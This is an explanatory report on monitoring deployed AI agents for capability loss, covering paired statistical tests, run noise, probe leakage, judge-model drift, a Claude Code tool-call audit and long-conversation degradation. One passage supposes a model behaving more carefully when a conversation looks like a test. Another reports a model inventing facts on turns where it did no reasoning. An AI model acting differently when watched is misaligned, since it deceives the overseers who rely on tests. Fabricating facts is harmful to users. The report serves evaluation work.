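The first two rows are controls that should not affect accuracy, and the test correctly flagged neither. The number of flips alone is a poor measure of harm, because the third and fourth rows have almost the same share of flips but only the fourth shows a loss.

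The claim that the test can detect drops of 0.3% comes from the Llama 70B result, a fall of 0.29 points on 20,282 questions. The evidence for this drop is modest, because Kübler and colleagues compared 13 altered models with their originals, and even if none had got worse, there would be about a 28% chance of at least one p-value of 0.025 or less. The much clearer loss in the smaller model makes a real loss in the 70B model more plausible. But with the same number of questions and flips, the test would detect a true drop of this size only about two-thirds of the time.

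Since only flips affect the result, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions with some added randomness, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions cut the set almost in half but kept 86% and 89% of the flips caused by two real alterations.

For an agent, this advice conflicts with the case for a regression set of easy tasks. An agent that never fails an easy task by chance can still fail it when a tool breaks, so that failure is unusually good evidence of a real loss. A shop could use tasks with uncertain outcomes to look for small losses and keep some easy ones to catch broken functions.

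### Why identical runs of an agent differ

All of these experiments used benchmark questions rather than agent tasks. An agent takes many steps, and a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran the whole set ten times with each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words). The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

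Runs still differed with the temperature set to 0, which should remove the randomness, because rounding errors on the chips vary. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

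Temperature 0 can also change the capability the shop wants to measure. One model's success rate with one harness was 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. Probes should therefore use the same settings as the deployed agent.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If the tasks are independent, two runs of an unchanged agent on 500 tasks would have different results on about 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5% of them. These differences go both ways and don't cause extra false alarms in McNemar's test, but they make real losses harder to detect. If the refund agent's 16-task loss came from 64 newly failed and 48 newly solved tasks, the p-value would be about 0.08 instead of 0.011.

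The next table shows how many tasks the shop would need in each run for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 76.8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The first row uses the formula in *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes an unpaired test for agents.

| Comparison | Tasks needed in each run |
|---|---|
| Different tasks in each run | about 2,040 |
| Same tasks, 8.8% flips | about 530 |
| Same tasks, 22.5% flips | about 1,360 |

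*AgentAssay* also requires the observed fall to reach a minimum size, so that trivial losses don't cause alarms. The minimum has to be smaller than the loss the shop wants to catch, because if the true fall equals the minimum, the observed fall will be too small about half the time, however many tasks the shop runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues used open models that are weaker than the best current ones, and some newer agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 every time and never fully solved 6, so only two tasks varied. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents that build web applications, the standard deviation of the overall grade across three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Opus 4.8. A shop therefore has to measure its own agent's noise by running the probes several times while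 nothing changes.

### Repeated runs and lucky baselines

Running each task several times reduces the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points requires about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point requires 36. On 500 tasks, that means 4,500 or 18,000 attempts per agent.

Repeating tasks doesn't replace testing a wide range of them. In an experiment in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one setup led another by an average of 0.054 across five tasks. Its 0.300 lead on one task added 0.06 to that average, more than the whole average lead. The author then ran each setup three times and compared the average results for each task, so the comparison still had five observations, not fifteen.

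The coin-toss calculation doesn't apply to averaged scores, because a task is no longer simply solved or failed. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for these. In a paired version, software randomly chooses whether to swap each task's old and new scores, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average falls by at least as much as it actually did.

Repeating each task can also reveal a loss of consistency that doesn't show in the average score. If an agent goes from always solving the same half of its tasks to solving every task half the time, its average stays at 50%, but the share of tasks it solves five times in a row drops from 50% to about 3%.

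Repeating the probes matters most for the baseline. If the shop runs them once at release and compares every later day with that result, luck in the first run affects every comparison. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about one baseline in eleven is at least 2 points too high. A baseline exactly 2 points too high would cause a false alarm on about 16% of days instead of 5%. If it were 2 points too low, the shop would detect a real 3-point fall on only about 5% of days.

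Teams can make this worse by choosing the version with the best test score and then using that score as the baseline, because the best of several scores is usually inflated by luck. Setting the baseline from fresh runs of the chosen version avoids this. Averaging ten fresh runs also raises the chance of detecting a 3-point fall on a given day from about 40% to about 60%, and the shop pays for them only once. Daily testing still creates many chances for a false alarm, so the shop needs a stricter limit or one of the sequential methods described earlier.

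### What 50 tasks a day can show

Outsiders can run probes too. MarginLab, which is not affiliated with the model companies, tests Claude Code every day. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults prompted the project. MarginLab uses the latest public version of Claude Code without a custom harness, so its results reflect faults in Anthropic's software as well as in the model.

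The tracker runs only 50 tasks a day. If the true success rate is near 50%, the standard error of one day's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds for a statistically significant change: 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for four weeks' 1,400.

Under these assumptions, a real fall of 10 points would be statistically significant on about 29% of days, and a fall of 5 points on about 10%. The tracker would need about 785 tasks, or 16 days, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall, and about 44 days for a 3-point fall. By comparison, the length limit that lowered Claude Code's score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3% lasted four days.

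Weekly averages reduce the noise but dilute short faults. If the success rate falls by 14 points for two days, the week's average falls by only 4 points, which is below the limit of 4.8. Repeating the same tasks each day and comparing the results in pairs would reduce the standard deviation of a day's score from 7 points to about 4.7, given the level of disagreement that Bjarnason and colleagues found. A tracker of this size would still be useful mainly for detecting large faults or losses that last for weeks.

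### Saturation, leaks and ageing

A set of probes becomes less useful as agents improve. When an agent solves every task in the set, the probes can still reveal a broken tool but not a loss that affects only harder tasks. The refund agent might handle every simple probe correctly while its success rate on complicated claims falls from 60% to 45%.

Tasks can also leak into training data. If a provider trains a new model on them, the agent's score may stay high while it gets worse at customers' requests. MarginLab takes its tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from software with strong copyleft licences. Scale Labs describes these licences as a legal deterrent to training on the code, but they don't make it technically impossible. The benchmark also has 276 tasks from private company code.

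Other probes go out of date. Suppose a test order has a fixed delivery date and the agent uses today's date. A refund is correct 10 days after delivery but not 31 days after, so an agent that correctly refuses on day 31 will seem to have failed. The shop can prevent this by also fixing the current date in the test or by recalculating the delivery date for each run. It also has to update the expected answers whenever its return policy changes. Otherwise an agent that still applies the old policy will keep a perfect score.

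Public benchmarks have similar problems. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They note that test environments change after release because the outside software they depend on changes. Their corrections raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. A benchmark with such defects can still rank agents reasonably well, but a change in one agent's score over time may come from the tasks rather than the agent.

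### Rare states and recognisable tests

If every task starts from a clean environment, as advised, the tests never reach rare states such as the resumed sessions in which Claude Code erased the model's reasoning. Even tests of the public version could miss that bug. According to Anthropic, a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

The shop can create some of these states deliberately. One probe might pause for two hours before the customer replies, another might fill the conversation until the harness has to shorten it, and a third might start with months of notes in the agent's memory. But the shop can only create states it has thought of, so it also needs evidence from real customers' sessions.

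A model or its provider may also recognise the probes. The same 500 messages from one account every night, about customers who don't exist, are easy to tell apart from normal traffic. If the model is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, or the provider gives known test accounts better service, the probes will overstate how well the agent serves customers. The shop can make the probes harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts, realistic records and irregular times.

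### Hidden and rotating tasks

Keeping the tasks private makes leaks less likely, although a provider still receives every task sent to its model. The correct outcomes and the grader can stay on the shop's computers. Because outsiders can't check private tasks for errors, the shop has to check them itself.

Replacing tasks regularly also limits leaks, saturation and ageing, but it makes scores harder to compare. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that the latest version of the benchmark removed 8 of 74 tasks and revised 20. That leaves at most 46 tasks unchanged. A new task has no earlier result to pair with, so the shop loses the advantage of McNemar's test. In the refund example with 8.8% flips, replacing every task would raise the number needed from about 530 to about 2,040.

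A compromise is to keep most tasks fixed and replace a few each month. The shop can run the old and new tasks together for several weeks to get a baseline for the new ones before dropping the old ones. If the agent gets worse during those weeks, however, the new baseline will be too low and hide part of the loss.

The shop can also generate variants from a template by changing the customer's name, the item and the number of days since delivery, and use a program to calculate the correct outcome for each. This makes memorised answers less useful and keeps the tasks similar. But a request on day 29 may be harder than one on day 5, so each variant should keep the features that affect difficulty.

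## Measuring capability in live use

Customers' real requests include the cases that probe tasks miss, but nobody has prepared the right answers to them. To measure capability on these requests, the shop has to combine weaker evidence from many tasks.

### Grouping tasks by capability

Hospitals usually monitor each AI task separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring tasks together when they use the same model and need the same capability, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts from records. It lists eight categories of capability and nine things to measure, from factual accuracy to how often staff edit the output.

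The main example is a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded visits and write discharge instructions for patients. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each kind of document, but too rarely to suggest a problem. When the hospital combines the reports from all three tasks, it finds that the errors happen when the input is longer than a certain length. Shortening the input fixes the errors in all three.

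Suppose the hospital checks 400 documents of each of the three kinds a month, and 2% normally lack something important. A fault then raises this share to 3% for all three kinds. If the hospital tests each task separately and keeps the total risk of a false alarm at about 5% a month, each test has only a 23% chance of detecting the fault, and the chance that at least one does is just over half. A single test on all 1,200 documents, with the same risk of a false alarm, has a 72% chance of detecting it.

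Pooling is worse when the fault affects only one task. If the rate doubles to 4% in discharge instructions and stays at 2% elsewhere, the pooled test detects the increase 45% of the time, while a separate test for discharge instructions detects it 64% of the time. A hospital would therefore want both kinds of test, with a stricter limit for each. Kellogg and colleagues reserve individual monitoring for very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatments without a person checking them.

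Kellogg and colleagues also question the assumption that medical AI always gets worse over time. A traditional model that predicts sepsis, for example, learns one task from one group of patients, and its accuracy falls as the patients change. The researchers argue that hospitals can't assume a general language model will decay in this way, because nobody trained it for a particular clinical task or population. They still expect its performance to differ between populations in ways that are hard to predict.

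Monitoring is just as necessary even though this argument makes decline less certain, because a harder mix of requests, like the one in the gift season, can lower a general model's success rate as easily as a specialised one's.

The paper is a proposal, and the hospital example is imaginary. Kellogg and colleagues did not run a trial, so there is no evidence yet of how many faults their system would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. They also do not say how often to test or where to set the limits.

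### Four signals from real tasks

The shop could group refunds, exchanges and price adjustments in the same way, because all three require the agent to count days. It then needs some sign of whether each task went well, and the table compares four possible signs.

| Signal | Example | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes | The courier confirms that a parcel was lost | Days or weeks | Many tasks never get one |
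| User corrections | A customer says the agent refunded the wrong order | Minutes or days | People correct only what they notice and object to |
| Tool-call patterns | The agent pays a refund without looking up the delivery date | None | A good agent may also change how it works |
| Scores from a judge model | A second model marks a refund as against policy | Seconds or minutes | The judge makes mistakes and can change |

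Only verified outcomes measure the success rate directly. User corrections can fall while the agent makes more mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes per 100 refunds, and the staff who approve the refunds correct 8 of those mistakes. After months of good results, they check less carefully and catch only 3 in 10. If the agent's mistakes then double to 20 per 100 refunds, corrections fall to 6. Kellogg and colleagues warn about this kind of over-reliance on automation.

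A tool-call pattern is most useful when the agent has skipped an essential step. The agent can't apply a 30-day refund limit without looking up the delivery date, so a refund issued without that lookup is a reason for concern even if the customer was entitled to it. The total number of lookups is weaker evidence, because an agent may need fewer after a software update that makes each lookup return more information.

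### When the judge changes instead of the agent

A judge model can score every task, which people can't. Kellogg and colleagues therefore recommend first screening all the output with automatic metrics and judge models, then having people review the flagged cases. They stress that a judge must be validated for each quality it assesses, and that people must recalibrate it periodically.

To validate a judge, the shop can ask staff to label a random sample of tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts. It then calculates how often the judge flags tasks the agent got wrong, and how often it mistakenly flags tasks the agent got right. Simple agreement would be misleading, because if the agent gets 90% of tasks right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the staff 90% of the time.

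Measuring how often a judge catches an agent's errors takes a large sample of tasks. An agent with a 10% error rate gets only about 20 of 200 random tasks wrong. If the judge flags 17 of those 20, its measured detection rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The operator can add failures from past incidents to the sample, although these may be easier to spot than typical ones.

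Even a validated judge can change later. Its provider may update the model, or someone may edit its prompt. With an agent error rate e, a judge that flags a share h of wrong tasks and a share f of right ones flags this share of all tasks:

e × h + (1 − e) × f

The table shows how changes in the judge can imitate or hide a change in the agent.

| What happens | Agent's error rate | Wrong tasks flagged | Right tasks flagged | All tasks flagged |
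|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10% | 85% | 5% | 13% |
| The agent gets worse | 20% | 85% | 5% | 21% |
| The judge becomes stricter | 10% | 85% | 14% | 21% |
| The agent gets worse and the judge becomes more lenient | 20% | 45% | 5% | 13% |

The shop can separate the second row from the third by keeping a set of old agent runs with verified outcomes and having the judge score them again every week. The runs never change, so if the judge used to flag 10 of 200 correct runs and now flags 28, the judge has changed. The shop should score this set before it blames the agent for a rise in flags.

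Stored runs don't reveal every error the judge makes, though. If the agent starts to write much shorter replies, an unchanged judge may misread the new style while still scoring the old runs correctly. A fault at the provider could also affect both the agent and the judge if they use the same model. The shop therefore needs people to label some new runs too.

Those labels have to include tasks the judge did not flag. In normal operation, the judge leaves 870 of 1,000 tasks unflagged, and 15 of those are wrong. In the last row of the table, it also leaves 870 unflagged, but 110 are wrong. Staff who review only flagged tasks never see these mistakes. If they also check 100 unflagged tasks at random, they find about 2 mistakes in the first case and 13 in the second.

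### What tool calls revealed about Claude Code

Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*), filed a detailed complaint about Claude Code on GitHub in April 2026. It included an audit of how the agent had used its tools. Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to the blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). He published the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* under the name benvanik (2026).

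The audit covers 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026, all from large programming projects. The table shows three of its measures.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

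An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code. Vanik describes cases where Claude inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it.

Tool calls provide far more data than finished tasks. If edits were independent, about 50 from each of the first two periods would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6.2% to 24.2%. Edits in the same session depend on one another, so the required number would be higher, but a busy team could still detect such a change within days.

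Vanik concluded that Anthropic had reduced how long the model thought before acting, and had then hidden the model's thinking from users in early March. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the thinking only changed the display. He named two other changes that could have affected how much the model thought. On 9 February, Claude Code began letting the new model, Opus 4.6, decide how long to think. On 3 March, the default effort dropped to medium.

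Vanik's own figures support Cherny on the first point. Vanik estimated the length of the hidden thinking from a signature attached to each block. The signature had closely tracked the length while the text was still visible. The typical length had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before Anthropic began hiding the thinking. It was about 560 just before the display change and 600 afterwards.

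The lower default effort can't explain the whole decline either. Files read per edit dropped from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, two weeks before the default changed. The timing better fits the introduction of the model's control over its own thinking. But Vanik says the problem remained even though he had turned that feature off and set the effort to maximum.

Cherny later examined sessions from another user who had already chosen high effort. *Thinking Depth Regression* quotes his comment that the model invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This suggests a real fault in how the model allocated its reasoning across turns. That fault is not among the three that Anthropic later confirmed, the earliest of which began on 4 March, so the decline in mid-February remains unexplained.

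Some of that decline may not be a loss of capability. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first few days of the audit to 5.2 in the week of 9 February, so most of the decline happened within the period that Vanik calls good. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in February, after the baseline begins, and a new model may work differently without working worse. In early March, the user went from running at most three sessions at once to running between five and ten or more, on more projects. The baseline also has only about 1,200 edits, compared with 15,000 in the last period.

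Other measures in the audit are weaker. Vanik's team wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its work when Claude used phrases such as "should I continue". The script intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before that date. But the team had added each phrase after an incident in which Claude used it, so the script was bound to match the later failures better than the earlier work.

The audit also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, which is almost certainly exaggerated. It lists 1,498 requests for February, but the user entered 5,608 prompts that month. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February count must be missing most of that month's requests. Neither Claude, which wrote the text of the audit, nor Vanik seems to have noticed the mismatch.

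The rise in interruptions makes it less likely that Claude had just become more efficient. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences. The audit is good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed and fairly good evidence that its work got worse for this team. It doesn't record how many tasks succeeded, so it can't show how much worse the work got.

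### Losses within a long conversation

Some capability losses develop within a single conversation and start again in the next. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) studied how a model's accuracy changes as its own earlier replies accumulate, and whether a monitor could detect the change without knowing the right answers.

In the first of two experiments, three models solved 48 maths problems that arrived in pieces over four to nine turns. One version gave the model the user's messages and its own earlier replies, while the other gave it only the user's messages.

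| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. Mistral often failed because it kept requesting more information after receiving everything the task required.

The second experiment used 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the right answer. Şenol matched the difficulty to each of three models and ran 30 conversations per model in two versions. In one version, the model received the whole conversation, and in the other, only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

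| Model | Turns 1–5, full conversation | Turns 6–20, full conversation | Turns 21–100, full conversation | Turns 21–100, correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy fell sharply within about twenty turns, even in conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions can't explain the drop. In those easy conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full conversation and 82–86% with the summary.

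The models showed few outward signs of failure. Şenol asked GPT-4o-mini each question several times and measured the similarity of its explanations, which he calls stability. As accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Coherence, which measures whether the steps in a reply contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The share of repeated answers that agreed fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed. A model that has the wrong number of crates in its conversation can reason clearly from that number and give almost the same wrong answer each time.

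### Why the detectors failed

Şenol applied five detectors to these measures, including CUSUM, DDM and ADWIN, and aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of conversations without a planned change. None gave a reliable early warning across models. The collapse began in the first turns, before a detector could establish a baseline for normal performance. Even when the detectors had access to the correct answers, most configurations had no threshold that met the false-alarm target.

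The conversations with correct summaries offered a fairer test, because accuracy stayed high until Şenol made the questions harder at planned points. He developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them to the other two models. CUSUM, applied to the accuracy record, detected the change in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 with Llama and 16 of the 18 with Gemma. However, it also raised an alarm in conversations where the difficulty never changed, in 6 of 12 with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

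This failure occurred partly because the monitor was designed not to raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34 in some conversations. When Şenol removed this delay in a later analysis, CUSUM found 13 to 15 of the 18 changes using the accuracy record, depending on the model. Using coherence, which can be measured without knowing the right answers, it found only 5 to 8, and usually later.

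The experiments have several limits. The models are small or old, and a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, was too good for the difficulty levels that Şenol had prepared. The tasks involve arithmetic and keeping track of changing quantities. Şenol worked alone, measured stability over the full 100 turns only for GPT-4o-mini, and planned some of the analyses after seeing data. The summary also shortened the text, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the correct state all at once, so we can't tell from the second experiment how much of the collapse came from the replies.

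The refund agent is less exposed to this problem if it looks up the order again before each decision, because the database gives it a correct summary. An agent that relies on what it wrote thirty messages earlier is working in conditions closer to those of Şenol's full-conversation test.

### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

Weak measures are only part of the problem. Şenol also shows that one conversation contains too little data to reveal a moderate drop, even if someone marks every answer immediately. Suppose a monitor looks at the last W turns of m conversations, which gives n = m × W answers. Let p₀ be the normal accuracy and p₁ = p₀ − δ the accuracy after a drop of δ. The bound follows in four steps:

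1. If answers are independent, the share of right answers normally varies around p₀ with a standard deviation of σ₀ / √n, where σ₀ = √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)).
2. To limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor sets its alarm line at p₀ − 1.645 × σ₀ / √n.
3. After the drop, the share varies around p₁ with a standard deviation of σ₁ / √n, where σ₁ = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)). It falls below the alarm line at least 80% of the time only if the line is at least 0.842 × σ₁ / √n above p₁.
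4. The drop therefore has to cover both distances:

δ ≥ (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √(m × W)

With a normal accuracy of 80% and one conversation of 20 turns, the alarm line is 65.3%, and the smallest drop the test can reliably detect is 24 points, to 56%. The next table gives the smallest detectable drop for more conversations, and two less optimistic figures. The first divides the 5% false-alarm risk among the 67 checks from turn 34 to turn 100. The second comes from Şenol's simulations of detectors, which had to find the drop within 33 turns.

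| Conversations combined | One check | 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | about 0.1 |

The drops Şenol had planned were between 0.1 and 0.3, so a single conversation was usually too short to reveal them. The bound also assumes that all the answers in the window come from after the change, which takes 20 turns for a 20-turn window.

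The same formula applies to an agent that produces one outcome per conversation. If the refund agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, the shop needs about 250 verified outcomes after a change to have an 80% chance that one check will detect a fall to 85%. Detecting a drop roughly half as large takes four times as many outcomes.

In a test on the real conversations, Şenol combined them six at a time. CUSUM then detected all three kinds of planned change with both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two combined streams without a change, and one of these four streams gave a false alarm. Even two streams without alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5% would take 59 streams without a change, none of which gave an alarm.

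### Combining tasks by time or by turn

How the shop should combine conversations depends on the kind of loss. A faulty update affects all conversations at once, so the shop should compare tasks from before and after the update. A loss caused by long history appears at about the same turn in every conversation. If the mix of short and long conversations doesn't change, neither does the daily average, and the shop can find the problem only by comparing early turns with late ones.

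The daily average can also fall when conversations get longer. Based on Llama's results from the full-conversation test, accuracy averages 38% over a conversation of 20 turns and 16% over one of 100. If customers gradually moved from 20-turn conversations to 100-turn ones, the overall success rate would fall by more than half, even though the agent performed as well as before at each turn. The shop should therefore record the turn number and conversation length with every outcome.

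### Single scores for agent drift

Some researchers want to combine several signals into one number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index for groups of agents that work together. It combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

- **Consistency of responses** has a weight of 0.30 and includes the similarity of answers to equivalent questions.
- **Tool use** has a weight of 0.25 and covers which tools the agents choose, in what order and with what settings.
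- **Coordination between agents** also has a weight of 0.25.
- **Limits on behaviour** have a weight of 0.20 and cover the length of replies, new kinds of errors and how often people have to intervene.

Each group contains three equally weighted measures. The index triggers an alarm when it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath reports a success rate of 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in those with a low index. These figures come entirely from a simulation of 847 workflows with synthetic labels. The paper's limitations section refers to financial services data and 18-month observation periods, but the method section describes only simulated workflows. The results show how Rath's model of drift behaves and are not evidence that real agents decline at this rate.

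Rath reports that people had to intervene three times as often in systems with a low index, but this comparison is partly circular because the index includes the rate of intervention.

The formula can hide a serious fault. The intervention measure makes up a third of a group with a weight of 0.20, so if it fell from 1 to 0, the index would fall by only 0.067. A system that started at 0.94, as Rath's simulated systems typically did, would still be at about 0.87. But a useful update that changed the agents' tool choices, order of steps and length of replies could lower several measures at once and cause a false alarm.

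Şenol's results suggest that an index that rewards similar answers could improve during a collapse, because GPT-4o-mini's explanations became more alike as it failed. Rath also uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, but in Şenol's conversations most of the accuracy was gone by then.

A shop can avoid these problems by setting a separate alarm for each measure and dividing the permitted false-alarm risk among them. Then a missing lookup before a refund can raise an alarm even if the other measures look normal.

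Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a narrower measure, which needs only the text of the conversation. It estimates how much one message helps to predict the next:

ε = 1 − (uncertainty about the next message when the current reply is known) / (uncertainty when it isn't)

Both uncertainties take the earlier message into account. If knowing the agent's reply reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 3, ε is 0.25. If ε falls towards zero, the harness could have stopped passing the reply on correctly, as when a relay drops part of a message.

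When Hafez and colleagues replaced replies with ones from other turns of the same conversation, the measure fell by 87–92%, so it reacts to broken connections. But it gave a clear reading for the model's side in only 25 of 58 conversations between people and language models. The original logs contained no known fault, and the researchers did not test how quickly the measure would detect one or how often it would raise a false alarm.

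## Changes in the tools, rules and facts an agent relies on

The methods described so far all monitor the agent's own work, so they can miss concept drift, which starts outside the agent. But a program can look up the new return policy, the renamed database field or the latest version of a software package, and compare it with what the agent assumes.

### Which changes produce an error message

The same kind of change can stop an agent with an error or leave it working normally on a false assumption.

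| What changes | Example with the refund agent | Does the agent get an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The order database renames the field for the delivery date | Yes, if the tool rejects unknown fields. If it returns an empty value instead, the agent may guess the date |
| Software package | A new version counts the day of delivery as day 1 instead of day 0 | No. An error appears only if the new version drops a function the agent needs |
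| Policy | The shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 | No, unless the refund tool enforces the new limit |
| Fact | The agent's notes contain the address of a warehouse that has closed | No. The problem appears when a parcel comes back |

In tests from *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), an agent that calls a renamed tool by its old name gets an "invalid/deprecated action" error. Errors like this show up in the system metrics.

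In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how many failures are this easy to see. They gave models a request and a list of tools, and checked whether each model called the right tool with the right values. Then they renamed fields, added outdated examples to the tool descriptions and added similar tools to the list, without changing what the original tools did. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

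In two sets of tasks, one of 300 and one of 200, these changes made the model fail 67 tasks it had solved before. A program that compared each call with the tool's current definition caught 65 of the 67 failures, usually because a required field or the name of the tool was missing. It missed older mistakes more often, passing 31 of the 102 failures on tasks the model had already got wrong before the change.

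When the program sent the model a list of the errors and asked for a corrected call, the success rate rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on the first set and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the second. Retrying without the error list added at most two percentage points. A team that uses such a repair step should count how often it runs, because a sudden increase in repairs may be the first sign that an interface has changed.

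In separate runs on the first set, adding one tool lowered the success rate the most, from 75.7% to 71.0%. Renaming and reordering fields lowered it by only 0.7 points and outdated examples by 1.3, which could be chance. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, lost only 2.5 points on the second set with all the changes combined.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only changes that keep a tool's meaning. Such a check would accept a call that reads the field "price" even if the field no longer includes tax.

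### Websites that get a new design

Some agents work through a web browser, where a redesigned page usually loads without an error. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The data and the 231 tasks are the same in every version. People solved 97% of the tasks in all six. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two small open models.

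| Agent | Version 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, reading the page's code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, using labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
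| Qwen-3 4B, trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The model's performance depended far more on the page's design when it used screenshots than when it read the page's code. Training on the oldest version raised the success rate on that version by one point and roughly halved it on the modern version. Training on five versions helped even on the sixth, which the model had not seen. All these agents fail most tasks in every version, so a leading model might lose much less when the design changes.

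A shop planning to redesign its site can test an agent on the same tasks on the old and new pages before the launch. *WebPageBench* (2026) has a switch for this that replaces one control on a page and keeps the task and its conditions the same, so a clear difference in success comes from that change.

### Old policies and old memories

An agent may keep following an old policy after a company adopts a new one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents looked up the rules in a document store that still contained an outdated policy, and they kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. An internal audit found the mistake. Customers were unlikely to report it because they couldn't easily tell that the rule had changed.

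A company could detect this kind of fault by logging which version of the policy the agent retrieved for each case and raising an alarm if that isn't the version in force. This wouldn't require judging any of the agent's decisions.

Facts about customers go out of date too. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an agent's memory false without directly contradicting it. For example, a customer who has her parcels sent to her office might mention that she has retired. It tests whether the model detects that the old fact no longer holds, rejects a question that assumes the old fact, and acts on the new one without a reminder. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in a question.

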